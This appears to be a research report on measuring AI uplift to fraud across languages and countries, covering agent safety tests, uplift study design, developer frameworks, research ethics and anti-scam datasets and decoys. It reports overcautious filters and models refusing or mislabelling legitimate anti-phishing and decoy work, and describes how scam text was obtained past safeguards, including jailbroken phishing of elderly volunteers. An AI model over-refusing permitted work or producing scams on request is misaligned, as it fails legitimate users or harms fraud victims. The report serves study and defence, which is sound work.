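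The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. In the chat exercise, South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. Each institute annotated its own languages, so a lenient team could make models look safer in its language.

Singapore and South Korea tried to make judging easier in a later test of data leaks. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) gave the judge between five and fifteen factual yes-or-no questions for each task. For example, they asked whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it contained sensitive information. They also counted how often an agent broke down before it reached the risky step, so that they wouldn't mistake those failures for safe behavior. The same approach would suit fraud, because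 a judge can more reliably tell whether a message contains a real bank's name and a request for a transfer than whether it is "harmful".

Canada's team tested another remedy, a small filter called Granite Guardian that checks prompts before they reach the agent. It flagged 99% of the fraud prompts in Telugu and all of them in Farsi. It did far better than the filters Gressel and colleagues tried on friendly romance-baiting messages, probably because the fraud prompts state the crime openly. But the team doesn't report how often the filter flagged harmless prompts, so these results don't show whether it can tell fraud from ordinary requests.

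### Later tests of agents

Research published since the joint exercises also points to weaker safeguards outside English. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (October 2026) tested ten models on 296 harmful requests in seven languages, including Chinese and Lao. Each request came with a web address, and the researchers recorded whether the model used its tool to retrieve the page. On average, the models did so for 46.9% of requests in English and 67.4% in other languages. Whether they then gave a harmful answer depended partly on how well they handled the language, so some of the harmless answers came from models that had agreed to help but failed.

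This average covers languages as different as Chinese and Igbo, and the requests weren't specifically about scams. It is therefore better evidence that a language gap exists than of how large the gap is for a gang writing in Chinese.

*Lumen-bench* (2026), another test of agents in several languages, warns about sample size, because running one task under many conditions produces many observations but only one independently written task. By that standard, Seah and colleagues had 77 fraud tasks, regardless of how many languages they used. *Lumen-bench* also cites a test in which five leading models behaved unsafely in 51% to 73% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity, so stronger models don't necessarily refuse more.

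Native speakers need to check test results in languages with few speakers online. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals in English and Somali. It used a model to judge the responses, and a Somali-speaking author checked a sample of the judgments. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) now recommends such a check wherever a model does the grading. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group behind the joint exercises.

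### Refusals, completed tasks and uplift

A pass rate measures how often a model declines to help, while uplift depends on how useful its help is when it doesn't decline. In Telugu, the larger model left 36% of the fraud tasks partly done, compared with 14% in English, so a scammer might have got less out of these agents in Telugu even though they refused less often. Canada's team also found that agents working in Farsi often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it. The team expects agents to become more dangerous in Farsi as they become more capable.

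France's institute proposed measures, which it called "uplift", that come closer to measuring how useful an agent is to criminals. One is the share of harmful tasks it receives that the agent completes. If an agent gets 64 criminal requests, refuses 30, tries and fails at 14, and completes 20, its pass rate (the share it refuses) is 47%, and France's measure is 31%. France's measure is more informative because it counts only the tasks the agent completed, not its failed attempts.

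This result still doesn't measure uplift, because the test had no comparison group. A scammer with a search engine and a translation program might complete 19 of the same 64 tasks. The network's 2026 guidance also treats uplift studies as a separate type of test, one that makes comparisons with a "status quo" such as internet search.

A study with a comparison group would also need a better outcome measure than whether the agent completed the task. When an agent in this exercise "sent" a phishing message, a simulated tool reported success, but no recipient read the message. The annotators checked whether the agent had done what the user asked. A message can pass that check even if it uses the wrong form of address or names an office that no longer exists.

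## How to measure what a model adds to fraud in one place

Uplift is the difference between two averages. To measure it in locale L, researchers would have some operators carry out a harmless imitation of a scam with a language model while others did the same without one. The uplift is then

U(L) = M(L) − B(L)

where M(L) is the average outcome with the model and B(L) is the average with the baseline, meaning the tools and labour a gang would otherwise use. Locale-specific uplift subtracts the same figure for a reference locale, R:

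D(L) = U(L) − U(R)

Suppose a model raises the compliance rate from 3% to 8% in Korean and from 8% to 9% in English. The uplift is 5 percentage points in Korean and 1 in English, so the locale-specific uplift for Korean, with English as the reference, is 4 points.

Researchers should assign operators and targets to the groups at random, so that the groups differ only in whether they have the model. The operators who get the model should also have the baseline tools, because a gang that starts using a chatbot keeps its scripts.

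### Choosing the baseline

The baseline has to include translation software, existing scripts and hired native speakers, since gangs had all of these before they had chatbots. Leaving one out can change the sign of the result, as these invented figures show.

| Operators | Compliance without a model | Compliance with a model | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English speakers targeting Americans | 8% | 9% | 1 |
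| Mandarin speakers with translation software, targeting Koreans | 3% | 8% | 5 |
| Hired Koreans with a tested script, targeting Koreans | 8% | 8% | 0 |

The locale-specific uplift is +4 points when the Korean baseline is translation software and −1 when it is hired Koreans. The first figure applies to a gang trying to enter the Korean market, and the second to a gang like the Longge Company, which already had Korean callers. A study should therefore report a separate result for each baseline, along with the baseline's cost.

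In the best-known experiment on AI-written phishing, the uplift also depends on the baseline. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues emailed 101 people, recruited mainly around universities, and counted how many clicked a link (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024). Generic scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, emails by human experts 54%, fully automated AI emails 54%, and AI emails that a person had improved 56%. The uplift from full automation is therefore 42 percentage points over generic scam emails and zero over expert-written ones.

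The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts wrote one email about a research project for everyone in their group, while the AI tool looked up each recipient online and tailored its email to that person's interests. An expert who spent half an hour on each recipient might have done better, but at a much higher cost.

The more dramatic of the two comparisons has spread further. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 56 papers on model-written phishing, cites an industry report that AI-enabled phishing operations reached click rates of up to 54%, against roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Both numbers exactly match the experiment's results, so they probably come from about 50 volunteers rather than from criminal campaigns. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), which uses such click rates to estimate risk, does mention that the human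 experts did equally well.

The pretext also affects the baseline click rate. In *Phishing in an Academic Community* (2018), researchers sent human-written phishing emails to three groups of 450 students. A message about PayPal drew clicks from 45%, one in the name of the university's IT department from 42%, and one about Quadmania, a campus festival, from 78%. The festival and IT emails were both well localised, so a local reference alone doesn't explain the gap between them. If the operators with a model happened to pick the festival and those without one picked PayPal, a study would find an uplift of 33 percentage points that came from the pretext rather than the writing.

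Researchers can give both groups the same pretext, which tests only the model's effect on the text, or let each group come up with its own, which also tests whether the model helps with that. The second design is closer to what gangs do, but it needs many operators because one lucky choice of pretext can decide the result.

Telephone baselines are harder to find. *A Framework for Predicting Phishing Websites using Neural Networks* (2011) describes a test in which human callers contacted 50 employees several times each and persuaded 16 of them (32%) to reveal their full online-banking login. The callers were the employees' colleagues, so the result is weak evidence of how often a stranger in a scam centre would succeed.

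### Differences and ratios

Which of two places has the larger uplift can depend on whether uplift is measured as a ratio or a difference. Suppose a model raises compliance from 2% to 4% in one place and from 10% to 13% in another. Compliance doubles in the first place and grows by a factor of only 1.3 in the second, but the second has the larger increase in percentage points, 3 against 2.

The difference is more useful than the ratio for estimating harm. If a gang contacts 10,000 people in each place, the model adds 200 victims in the first and 300 in the second. The ratio measures how much the gang's business grows relative to its previous size, which may matter more to its boss.

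Neither measure shows whether the model makes a place profitable to target. If a gang needs a compliance rate of 3% to cover its costs, the place where compliance rises from 2% to 4% becomes profitable only with the model, whereas the other place was profitable anyway. The model could then add 400 victims per 10,000 people contacted in the newly profitable place, because the gang wouldn't have contacted anyone there without it. A study should publish all four rates so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

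### Choosing the outcome

Native speakers' ratings are the cheapest outcome to collect. Korean readers who don't know which messages a model wrote could judge whether each one sounds like a court clerk and mark any wrong title, agency or procedure. This is the most direct test of localisation, and it harms nobody. But fraudsters may not make more money from a flawless message than from a slightly clumsy one. Korean and American raters may also use a five-point scale differently, which makes it hard to compare uplift between the two countries in rating points.

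Stated compliance, which the American voice experiment used, measures something one step closer to fraud. It works for stories that would be too cruel to act out, but people can't reliably predict what they would do if a prosecutor called.

Harmless real actions, such as clicking a link or ringing back a number, avoid that problem, but the action has to mean about the same thing in each locale. A click doesn't if banks in one country have told customers never to open links and banks in the other send links every week.

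The choice can change the result greatly, as an experiment at Google DeepMind shows. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. In the finance task, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They then either chatted with a model that secretly argued for one fund or read cards that favoured one. These are the results for the group whose model was instructed to manipulate, calculated from the published counts.

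| Finance task | With the model | With cards | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the model or cards favoured | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy | 62% | 52% | 10 |
| Asked to speak to a financial adviser | 20% | 17% | 3 |

The last difference is small enough to be chance. In a similar task about food supplements, the differences were only 9, 1 and 1 points. The model would therefore appear to be a powerful manipulator in a study that measured only beliefs about funds, but would appear to have almost no effect in one that measured only spending on supplements.

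Counting operator hours reveals savings that all these measures miss. If a worker takes 40 hours to bring one victim to the point of paying without a model and 8 hours with one, the model has cut the labour by 80%, even if the compliance rate is the same. Researchers can measure this in a simulation with actors as victims. The price of the model alone would be a misleading measure because it is tiny. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a tailored email at US$0.002 to US$0.004.

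Profit per hour combines everything:

profit per hour = people contacted per hour × compliance rate × average loss per victim − costs per hour

Gangs care about the average loss, but no ethical experiment can observe it, so researchers have to take it from police figures. A fivefold error in that number would hide most differences between tools. For a study in several locales, it is probably most practical to use a harmless real action as the main outcome and to record operator hours as well. Ratings would help explain the result, for example by showing that the model kept naming an agency that no longer exists.

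### How many people a study needs

A study should be large enough to have an 80% chance of finding a real effect (80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two compliance rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. For a rise from 5% to 8%, the sum in square brackets is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211, and the squared difference is 0.0009. That gives about 1,055 people per group, or 2,110 altogether.

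A realistic success rate for scams run without a model is low. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company who each received about eight simulated phishing emails. They took a dangerous action, such as entering a password, after 4.14% of the emails. Scams aimed at random strangers probably succeed far less often. If a model raised the success rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, a study would need more than 23,000 people per group to detect the change.

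A study comparing two locales needs four groups, and chance affects all four averages. To detect a three-point gap between the two uplifts, it needs about 2,110 people in each group, roughly twice as many as the study in one place. The total is about 8,440 people, four times as many as in that study. The exact number depends on the four rates.

The formula also assumes that targets respond independently, but an operator's skill affects the responses of every target they deal with. Suppose each group has 20 operators who handle about 53 targets each, and differences between operators account for 2% of the variation in responses. The required number of targets then grows by a factor of 1 + 52 × 0.02, or about 2, so the study would need around 40 operators per group. Giving the original 20 operators more targets would help much less.

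Most existing experiments are too small for questions of this kind. The email experiment had 101 participants, enough to distinguish a rate of 54% from one of 12%, which takes only about 16 people per group. But AI and human experts tied in that experiment, and with 25 people per group, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, so the model could have been much better or much worse than the experts. With about 110 listeners per recording, as in the American voice experiment, a researcher could reliably detect an increase from 5% only if the new rate reached about 17%.

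### What recent experiments have and haven't measured

The DeepMind experiment by Akbulut and colleagues comes closest to the design above, because it has a comparison group, real choices and participants in three countries. They found differences between countries on every outcome. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the United States or the United Kingdom in 22 of 24 comparisons, while American and British participants mostly resembled each other.

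These results show that behavior differs between countries, but not whether uplift does. For the country comparisons, the researchers combined everyone in a country, including those who had only read the cards. Indian participants were more willing to commit money in the health and policy tasks, but they might have been just as willing without the model. To find out whether uplift differs between countries, the researchers would need to subtract the card readers' rate from the model group's rate in each country and compare the results. With roughly 370 people per group, they could reliably detect a gap between two countries' uplifts in the finance task only if it was at least about 14 points.

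Cards on a screen are also a poor substitute for a human scammer, who can answer questions and flatter. The experiment tested a model that manipulates the person talking to it. Akbulut and colleagues explicitly exclude using a model to write deceptive content, which is how most scam centres seem to use one.

Another recent test had no comparison group. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails in English to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them clicked on a link. News reports gave this as 11%, but the volunteers received 268 emails in total, so only 4.5% of the emails succeeded. In the 2021 company study, before ChatGPT existed, about 5.7% of simulated emails drew a click. The two groups are too different for a proper comparison, but their similar click rates show why a success rate without a baseline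 can't measure uplift. The Reuters report on the test, carried by Carrier Management (2025), notes that the results also don't rank the chatbots by their ability to deceive.

Experiments on voice are rarer still. Only three of the 56 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed concern voice phishing, and most of the rest are about email. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) is a useful template for an Asian study because it uses a call from a fake prosecutor and treats suspicion as rising and falling during the scam. However, it tests warnings rather than what a language model adds for the caller.

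### The UK institute's fraud test

The UK's AI Security Institute takes fraud more seriously than most bodies that test advanced models. Its research agenda lists criminal misuse among the most serious emerging risks, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) describes its main fraud test so far. The researchers worked with police and policy experts to write sequences of 12 requests, running from planning to avoiding detection, for romance scams, impersonation of company bosses and identity theft. They tested 14 models on these sequences in 20,088 differently configured evaluations.

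A judge model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on how ready it was to use in a fraud ("actionability") and, separately, on how much it improved on a web search. For actionability, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or generic information. For improvement on a web search, 67.5% scored 1 or 2. Mai and colleagues conclude that the information text models provide adds relatively little to fraud unless the user makes a serious effort to bypass the safeguards.

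The baseline is the weak point, as the paper acknowledges, because nobody carried out the same tasks with a search engine. Instead, experts estimated what a search would probably have found, and the judge model applied their standard. The test also drew on British law and crime data and didn't compare locales.

A criminal can also choose which model to use, so the result for the most helpful one is more relevant to him than an average over 14. Two of the models were open-weight models that someone had trained further to remove the safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored 4 or more for actionability, compared with 5.6% across all 14. The institute's summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, states that high-scoring answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures don't seem to support this, because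 the two altered models account for only about one in fifteen evaluations. Even at a rate of 22.5%, they can have produced only about a quarter of the high-scoring answers.

More importantly, the test measures whether a model tells a criminal something useful. The workers in Cambodia and Myanmar mostly wanted translations and replies, which they could use without learning anything about fraud. A model could therefore score low for information and still save them a lot of work. The institute is building tests that cover other media and plans to analyse data on how people use AI, which could fill part of this gap.

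### Fraud in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish frameworks that describe which dangers would make them delay a model or add safeguards. These frameworks mostly deal with single disasters, so fraud, which consists of many separate losses, fits them poorly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that threat modelling typically starts from the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its framework tracked in April 2025 and left it to its usage rules. Google's framework covers harmful manipulation, and the experiment by Akbulut and colleagues grew out of Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro.

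The clearest exception is Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which lists large-scale fraud, extortion and scams as a catastrophic outcome (Cyber 3) and names pig butchering and impersonation among the examples. It describes the threat as a great expansion of such scams at significantly lower cost or in less time than would be possible without advanced AI. This defines uplift with cost and time as the outcomes.

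Meta's baseline is a world without general-purpose AI. An outcome is "net new" only if it would be impossible at that scale or cost with other existing tools. Scams of all kinds already take roughly US$100 billion a year in East and Southeast Asia, so a large total alone wouldn't meet this condition, but a sharp fall in the cost of running a scam might. A company releasing a new model might prefer to compare it with the models already on the market. By that weaker standard, each new model adds only a little, even if all of them together add a lot.

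In the earlier version of Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, the threshold was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Almost no scam would meet that test, because people can carry out every step by hand. In the current version, a model is high-risk if it could "substantially contribute" to a threat.

For Cyber 3, Meta looks for the biggest bottlenecks in scam operations and tests whether a model could remove them. Its examples are moving money through chains of accounts and managing tens of thousands of fake profiles. This is a sensible choice, given how much trouble Korean gangs had finding bank accounts. But Meta gives no numerical threshold for fraud. Its hacking tests do have one, and a model that solves at least 75% of simple challenges in any category within ten attempts goes on to harder tests. The fraud section also doesn't require separate results by language or country.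 A model that made scams feasible in one small country could do severe harm to people there without that harm counting as a catastrophe.

### Consent, deception and vulnerable people

Researchers can't tell participants exactly what a study is testing, because people who expect a fake message will look for it. In the email experiment, Heiding and colleagues told people they would receive targeted marketing emails and explained the truth only afterwards. Heiding and Lermen told their older volunteers they were joining a behavioural study on emails, which was true but incomplete. An ethics board approved both studies.

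The case for such deception is that no honest method gives the same information, the harm is small and participants learn the truth at the end. The objection is that people who agreed only to receive emails haven't agreed to be tricked, and some feel humiliated when they find out. Gressel and colleagues describe their method as authorised deception, which usually means that people agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them about some details. Such an agreement seems the best basis for a study of scams. People could sign up to receive a few simulated scams at unannounced times over six months.

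Such people would be more alert than ordinary targets. Heiding and Lermen suspect their volunteers, who received several emails within days, were too. Alertness lowers compliance in both groups. It probably shrinks the difference between them, which makes a real effect harder to find, but it doesn't create uplift where there is none.

Consent of this kind still can't justify every pretext. A convincing call from a fake prosecutor makes the listener fear prison, and that fear can lead to suicide, as it did for the jobseeker in 2020. The researcher would also be impersonating an official, which is a crime in many countries. Researchers in South Korea could pose as a parcel firm in live calls and test the prosecutor script only on people who know they are hearing an imitation. The results would then be weakest for the scam that costs Koreans the most money, but that is an acceptable limitation.

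Whether to include older people is a harder question, because excluding them would protect them from the study but leave researchers knowing less about a group that scammers target. One of the people who clicked in California was an 85-year-old retired doctor. Shortly before, he had nearly lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. Heiding and Lermen took no money or bank details and showed an explanation as soon as someone clicked. Those precautions seem sufficient for a study that sends an email, but they would not be enough for one that befriends a lonely person for a week, because losing the friendship would itself hurt that person.

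The operators also need protection, or at least supervision, because an uplift study has to teach them to run a scam and then let them practise. Researchers can limit the danger by using staff they know, assigning each person only one stage of the scam, and keeping hold of the scripts.

### Whether to publish the weakest places

A good study would list the places where a model helps scammers most. Gangs could use that list to decide where to go next, but banks, police forces and telephone companies in those places also need it, as do developers deciding which language to work on first.

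Researchers disagree about how much to reveal. Heiding and Lermen planned to release the code and data from their safeguard tests, and they print a complete phishing email that a chatbot wrote. Mai and colleagues share their prompts and detailed grading rules only with verified researchers. Meta leaves out the detailed steps of its threat scenarios. The international agent exercise published pass rates by language but did not name the two models.

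A gang can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes good Thai and agrees to help, and can tell from its takings whether the messages work. A consumer agency in a small country probably has no one assigned to check, so it may not know unless someone publishes the results. Withholding the size of a gap therefore protects people less than it seems to, though withholding the exact prompts still makes abuse harder.

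Researchers who find a security flaw in software often tell its maker first and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. The same rule would work for a hosted chatbot, because its developer can use that time to improve its safeguards in Thai or Khmer. It works less well for a downloadable model, because copies stay in use whatever the developer does. In that case, researchers should use the delay to prepare local banks and police. After the delay, researchers should publish the gap between locales but withhold material that would let readers reproduce the scam.

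### Why crime statistics can't settle the question

It would be much easier to look at whether fraud rose after ChatGPT appeared. The trouble is that the number of recorded cases depends on three things at once:

recorded cases = attempts × share that succeed × share that victims report

If the share of victims who go to the police rises from 10% to 15%, recorded fraud grows by half with no increase in victims. If a model lets gangs double their attempts while banks halve the success rate, recorded fraud stays flat even though the model made a large difference.

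A rise in fraud reports doesn't by itself show that language models increased fraud. Heiding and colleagues, who describe phishing as well suited to automation, note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. But the annual number had already passed 300,000 in 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't explain the rise.

Policing and defences in Southeast Asia have changed as quickly as the models. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) reports one operation in which Meta disabled over 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres and Thai police made 21 arrests. The same month, Meta signed an anti-scam agreement with other companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Any of these changes could explain a fall in reported Thai losses that spring, while losses could also rise because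 gangs had moved or more victims had come forward.

Police records also seldom show whether a scammer used a model, let alone which one. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wants a new taskforce to collect this information from police forces, according to Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce*. This would help, but a count of AI-assisted cases, like the American figure for "AI-enabled" fraud, wouldn't measure uplift.

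Statistics are more informative when a model changes suddenly in one language but not in another. If a developer greatly improved its model's Khmer on a known date, researchers could compare the change in scam losses among Khmer speakers with the change among Lao speakers over the same months. The comparison works only if losses in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. A raid on a large compound, or a new bank rule in one of the two countries, would invalidate it.

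## Fraud-prevention work that needs scam text, and rules that leave room for it

A program learns to recognise a fake prosecutor's call from examples of such calls, and a bank needs realistic examples to train its clerks to interrupt one. A crude filter would block these examples, such as a dialogue in which an official accuses an innocent person of a crime and then asks about his savings. Four projects obtained such text in different ways.

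| Project | Where the scam dialogue came from | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScriptMind (South Korea) | Police recordings of real calls | 571 calls | Warn victims by predicting the scammer's next step |
| TeleAntiFraud-28k (China) | Real calls in new voices, imitations and role-play | 28,511 recordings, almost half of them scams | Detect fraud in speech |
| ScamGPT-J (Singapore) | Mostly ChatGPT, working from real scam messages | 902 chats | Show users what a scammer would write next |
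| Chatterbox (United States) | Live conversations with scammers | 568 scammer accounts | Learn scammers' tactics and payment details |

### Real calls and written imitations

*SCRIPTMIND* trains a model on transcripts of scam calls from 2015 to 2019, in all of which the caller poses as a prosecutor. A police researcher published the anonymised transcripts on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The team, which includes police staff, ran the model only inside a closed police network and didn't release it, because criminals could use it to write scams. It makes sense to be more careful with the model than with the transcripts, because gangs already have scripts, and a program that produces new lines on demand would help them more than old transcripts.

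The transcripts are out of date because the callers claim to work for a prosecution service that South Korea replaced in October 2026. To keep a detector current, defenders have to collect new recordings from victims or ask a model to rewrite the old calls to fit the new offices, a request that looks the same as one from a gang.

Detectors must also train on genuine calls that sound alarming. Half of ScriptMind's 22,712 training examples come from a scenario in which a real police officer summons somebody. Without such examples, a detector could learn to treat any caller who mentions the police as a criminal.

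*TeleAntiFraud-28k* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a subsidiary of the phone company China Mobile dealt with privacy. Software transcribed real calls, the team removed identifying details, and a speech program read the transcripts aloud in new voices. A language model then wrote variations on these calls. Models also acted out new calls, with one playing the fraudster, one the victim and a third supervising, which added kinds of fraud that were rare in the recordings. But none of the dataset's seven fraud categories is specifically for police impersonation, although it is among China's most common frauds.

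Tan, See and Kok (2025), at the National University of Singapore, replied to scammers to collect real messages for *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, but got too few to train a model. They gave ChatGPT screenshots from news reports and police warnings, along with scenarios of their own, and it wrote 90 scam chats involving fake officials, jobs, romances and investments. An older OpenAI model then produced ten variants of each, and the researchers corrected or discarded the poor ones. The safeguards of the time didn't stop OpenAI's models from writing hundreds of scams for the researchers, and probably wouldn't have hindered a gang that asked in the same way.

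### How well the detectors worked

General-purpose models often flagged calls from real police officers as scams. If half of ScriptMind's test examples were legitimate, as in the full dataset, Claude 3.5 Haiku flagged about 66% of the legitimate ones as fraud, Gemini 2.0 Flash 58% and GPT-4o 20%. All three missed almost no scams, but Claude and Gemini did so by flagging most calls. A much smaller Korean model, after training on the police data, flagged about 2% of the legitimate examples and missed about 2% of the scams. Newer commercial models would probably do better. The small model's 2% false-alarm rate applies only to police summonses, since the legitimate examples included no calls from banks or hospitals.

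In theory, a victim who sees the scammer's next line predicted correctly will hang up. The team recruited 98 people, told them that the caller might be a prosecutor or a scammer, and played them a staged call. When the caller asked about bank accounts, people who had seen predictions throughout rated their suspicion at 6.27 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.00 for people who got a single warning at that point and 5.23 for those who got none. The team concludes that repeated predictions work better than one warning, but most of the benefit seems to come from having any warning.

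The design also favoured the warnings, because the team showed only predictions it judged accurate. More importantly, every participant heard a scam, so the experiment can't show whether an alert bearing the police logo would also make people hang up on a real investigator.

ScamGPT-J works on a similar principle. It always writes what a scammer would say next, so its suggestions should match a scammer's messages and look absurd beside a friend's messages. Twenty volunteers supplied their own chat histories, and each tested either ScamGPT-J or the same model without the scam training. ScamGPT-J's replies suited 14 of 16 scam chats but only 4 of 14 ordinary ones. The other model's replies suited 3 of 19 scam chats.

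In a separate survey of 78 people, those who saw predicted replies and a scam score judged 95% of chats correctly, against 90% for those without help. Tan and colleagues found the largest gain for fake job offers, which only 64% of people recognised unaided. But the researchers had prepared the predictions by hand and set the scores from the correct answers, so the survey shows how much a perfect detector would help. When they showed people a real model's verdict and reasons, accuracy was 93.5%, slightly below the 95.1% for people who saw neither.

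The Chinese project reports F1 scores, which fall when a model misses scams or raises false alarms. An audio model's fraud-detection score rose from 58.5 out of 100 to 84.8 after training on the dataset. Doubao-1.5-Pro, a general-purpose model working from transcripts, scored 36.1, about what a program would get by calling everything a scam.

Ma and colleagues argue that audio contains clues, such as tone and pauses, that a transcript loses. Their own method loses them too, because they used a speech program to generate the audio from transcripts. They also had the program add urgency or false warmth to the scam calls, so the trained model may partly have learned to detect those additions.

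### Decoys that talk to scammers

A decoy poses as a victim. *Send to which account?* (2025) describes some simple early decoys. Re:Scam answered scam emails from fixed templates, and Lenny kept phone scammers busy with recorded clips. A language model can respond to what the scammer says, which makes much longer conversations possible.

Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025), in *Victim as a Service*, built a system called Chatterbox to study scams that develop over weeks. They invented 37 people with life stories and AI-made selfies, and gave them accounts on Truth Social and Bluesky. In seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and Chatterbox conversed with 568 of them. Conversations of at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and the longest lasted 46 days. In one chat, a scammer accidentally pasted a request in Chinese, apparently meant for a chatbot, to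 improve a sentence about sincere communication.

Payment details were hard to obtain. Scammers gave a cryptocurrency address in only 2.9% of conversations and an account on the payment service Cash App in 3.7%, typically after 70 or more messages. The language model cost about US$73 a month, not counting the staff, who approved the first ten exchanges with each scammer and checked in regularly after that. The system also worked only in English.

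Brandon Tan Jun Wen, a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, wants governments in the region to use AI decoys against scammers. In Fulcrum's *Using Large Language Models to Disrupt Scammers in Southeast Asia*, he proposes that police units build decoys that speak English, Malay, Mandarin and local dialects, and pose as the kinds of people scammers target. The proposal is modelled on Western Amber, a system built by the YouTuber Kitboga and his team, which calls known scam centres and wastes scammers' time by playing characters such as an elderly author seeking a publisher.

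Wasting scammers' time works better against callers than against people who type. A caller can talk to only one person at a time, whereas a scam-centre worker with dozens of chats open loses little by adding a fake one. If the first contact is itself a chatbot, as in the Date Bait scheme, the decoy would only occupy another program. Calling suspicious numbers is also risky because scammers in Japan have displayed real police numbers, so a decoy that called back might tie up a police station.

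Fulcrum also warns that scammers may adapt and that governments may quarrel over centres with ties to prominent politicians, but it doesn't discuss the workers. Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil said that his captors in Myanmar beat him for poor results, and a decoy that wastes a week of a captive's time could lead to another beating. Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge that many scammers are trafficking victims, but their argument that the study should cause scammers no tangible injury because it doesn't identify them overlooks punishment by the bosses.

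Wasting a scammer's time is harder to justify than blocking a payment, although both can lower a captive's results. Nobody thinks a bank should let the payment through, but blocking it saves a particular person's money, while the benefit of wasted time is spread across many people and hard to measure. The case for decoys is stronger when they collect evidence and then stop, as the system described in *ScamChatBot* (2024) did. It posed as someone locked out of a social media account and ended the chat once the scammer had provided several payment accounts.

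### What current usage policies allow

Chatterbox's developers first tried OpenAI's models and Llama 3. The models often refused to reveal an invented victim's personal details or to go along with a scammer's requests, and their long, stilted replies led some scammers to ask whether they were talking to an AI. The team eventually used two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The Singapore researchers, by contrast, had no trouble getting ChatGPT to generate scams.

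OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban using its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and contain no general exception for fraud research. Read literally, the ban covers a decoy, because a decoy deceives the scammer. OpenAI also forbids users of ChatGPT agent, its tool for carrying out tasks online, from concealing AI's role in an interaction, which a decoy has to do.

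Police need OpenAI's review and approval for any law-enforcement use. Other partners can ask for a case-by-case exception, which depends on who they are, what they plan to do and which precautions they take. The policies' only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement, so a bank or university can't tell from them how likely it is to get an exception.

Another clause restricts training models on OpenAI's output if they are meant as substitutes for OpenAI's own. It probably allows a small scam detector, which is hardly a substitute for ChatGPT. It is less clear whether the clause allows a model such as ScamGPT-J, which holds conversations, so a cautious university lawyer would want to check first.

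Anthropic's policy of 12 November 2026 lets researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, according to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. The summary includes no equivalent program for fraud. In an earlier policy update, Anthropic admitted that its exceptions for police back-office and analytical tools had made it hard to tell which uses it permitted. It reworded the rules without changing what they allowed.

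### Four ways for a developer to respond

| Response | What it stops | Whom it burdens | In languages the staff can't read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse by content | Openly criminal requests | Trainers, researchers, people checking a message | Poor, since staff don't notice either kind of mistake |
| Judge an account's behaviour over time | Large-scale operations, even if each message is harmless | Decoy projects, call centres | Better, since volume and timing need no translation |
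| Share signals with messaging firms and banks | The gang's accounts on other services | People whose details get onto a list by mistake | Good, since a wallet address is the same in every language |
| Verify police, banks and researchers | Little by itself, but makes strict rules for everyone else more bearable | Small groups without credentials | Depends on knowing local institutions |

Refusing requests by their content takes little effort and works before any harm occurs, but it can block requests that mention scams for a harmless purpose. In *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026) had five open-weight models sort 70,015 prompts into phishing and harmless ones. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly labelled 26% of the harmless prompts as phishing, and Gemma 2 27B wrongly labelled 5%. Many of the mislabelled prompts were about protection against phishing, such as one on how to recognise imitations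 of Amazon's web address. The researchers had told the models to choose "phishing" when in doubt, which must have made such mistakes more common. Content filters also let through the friendly messages used in romance-baiting.

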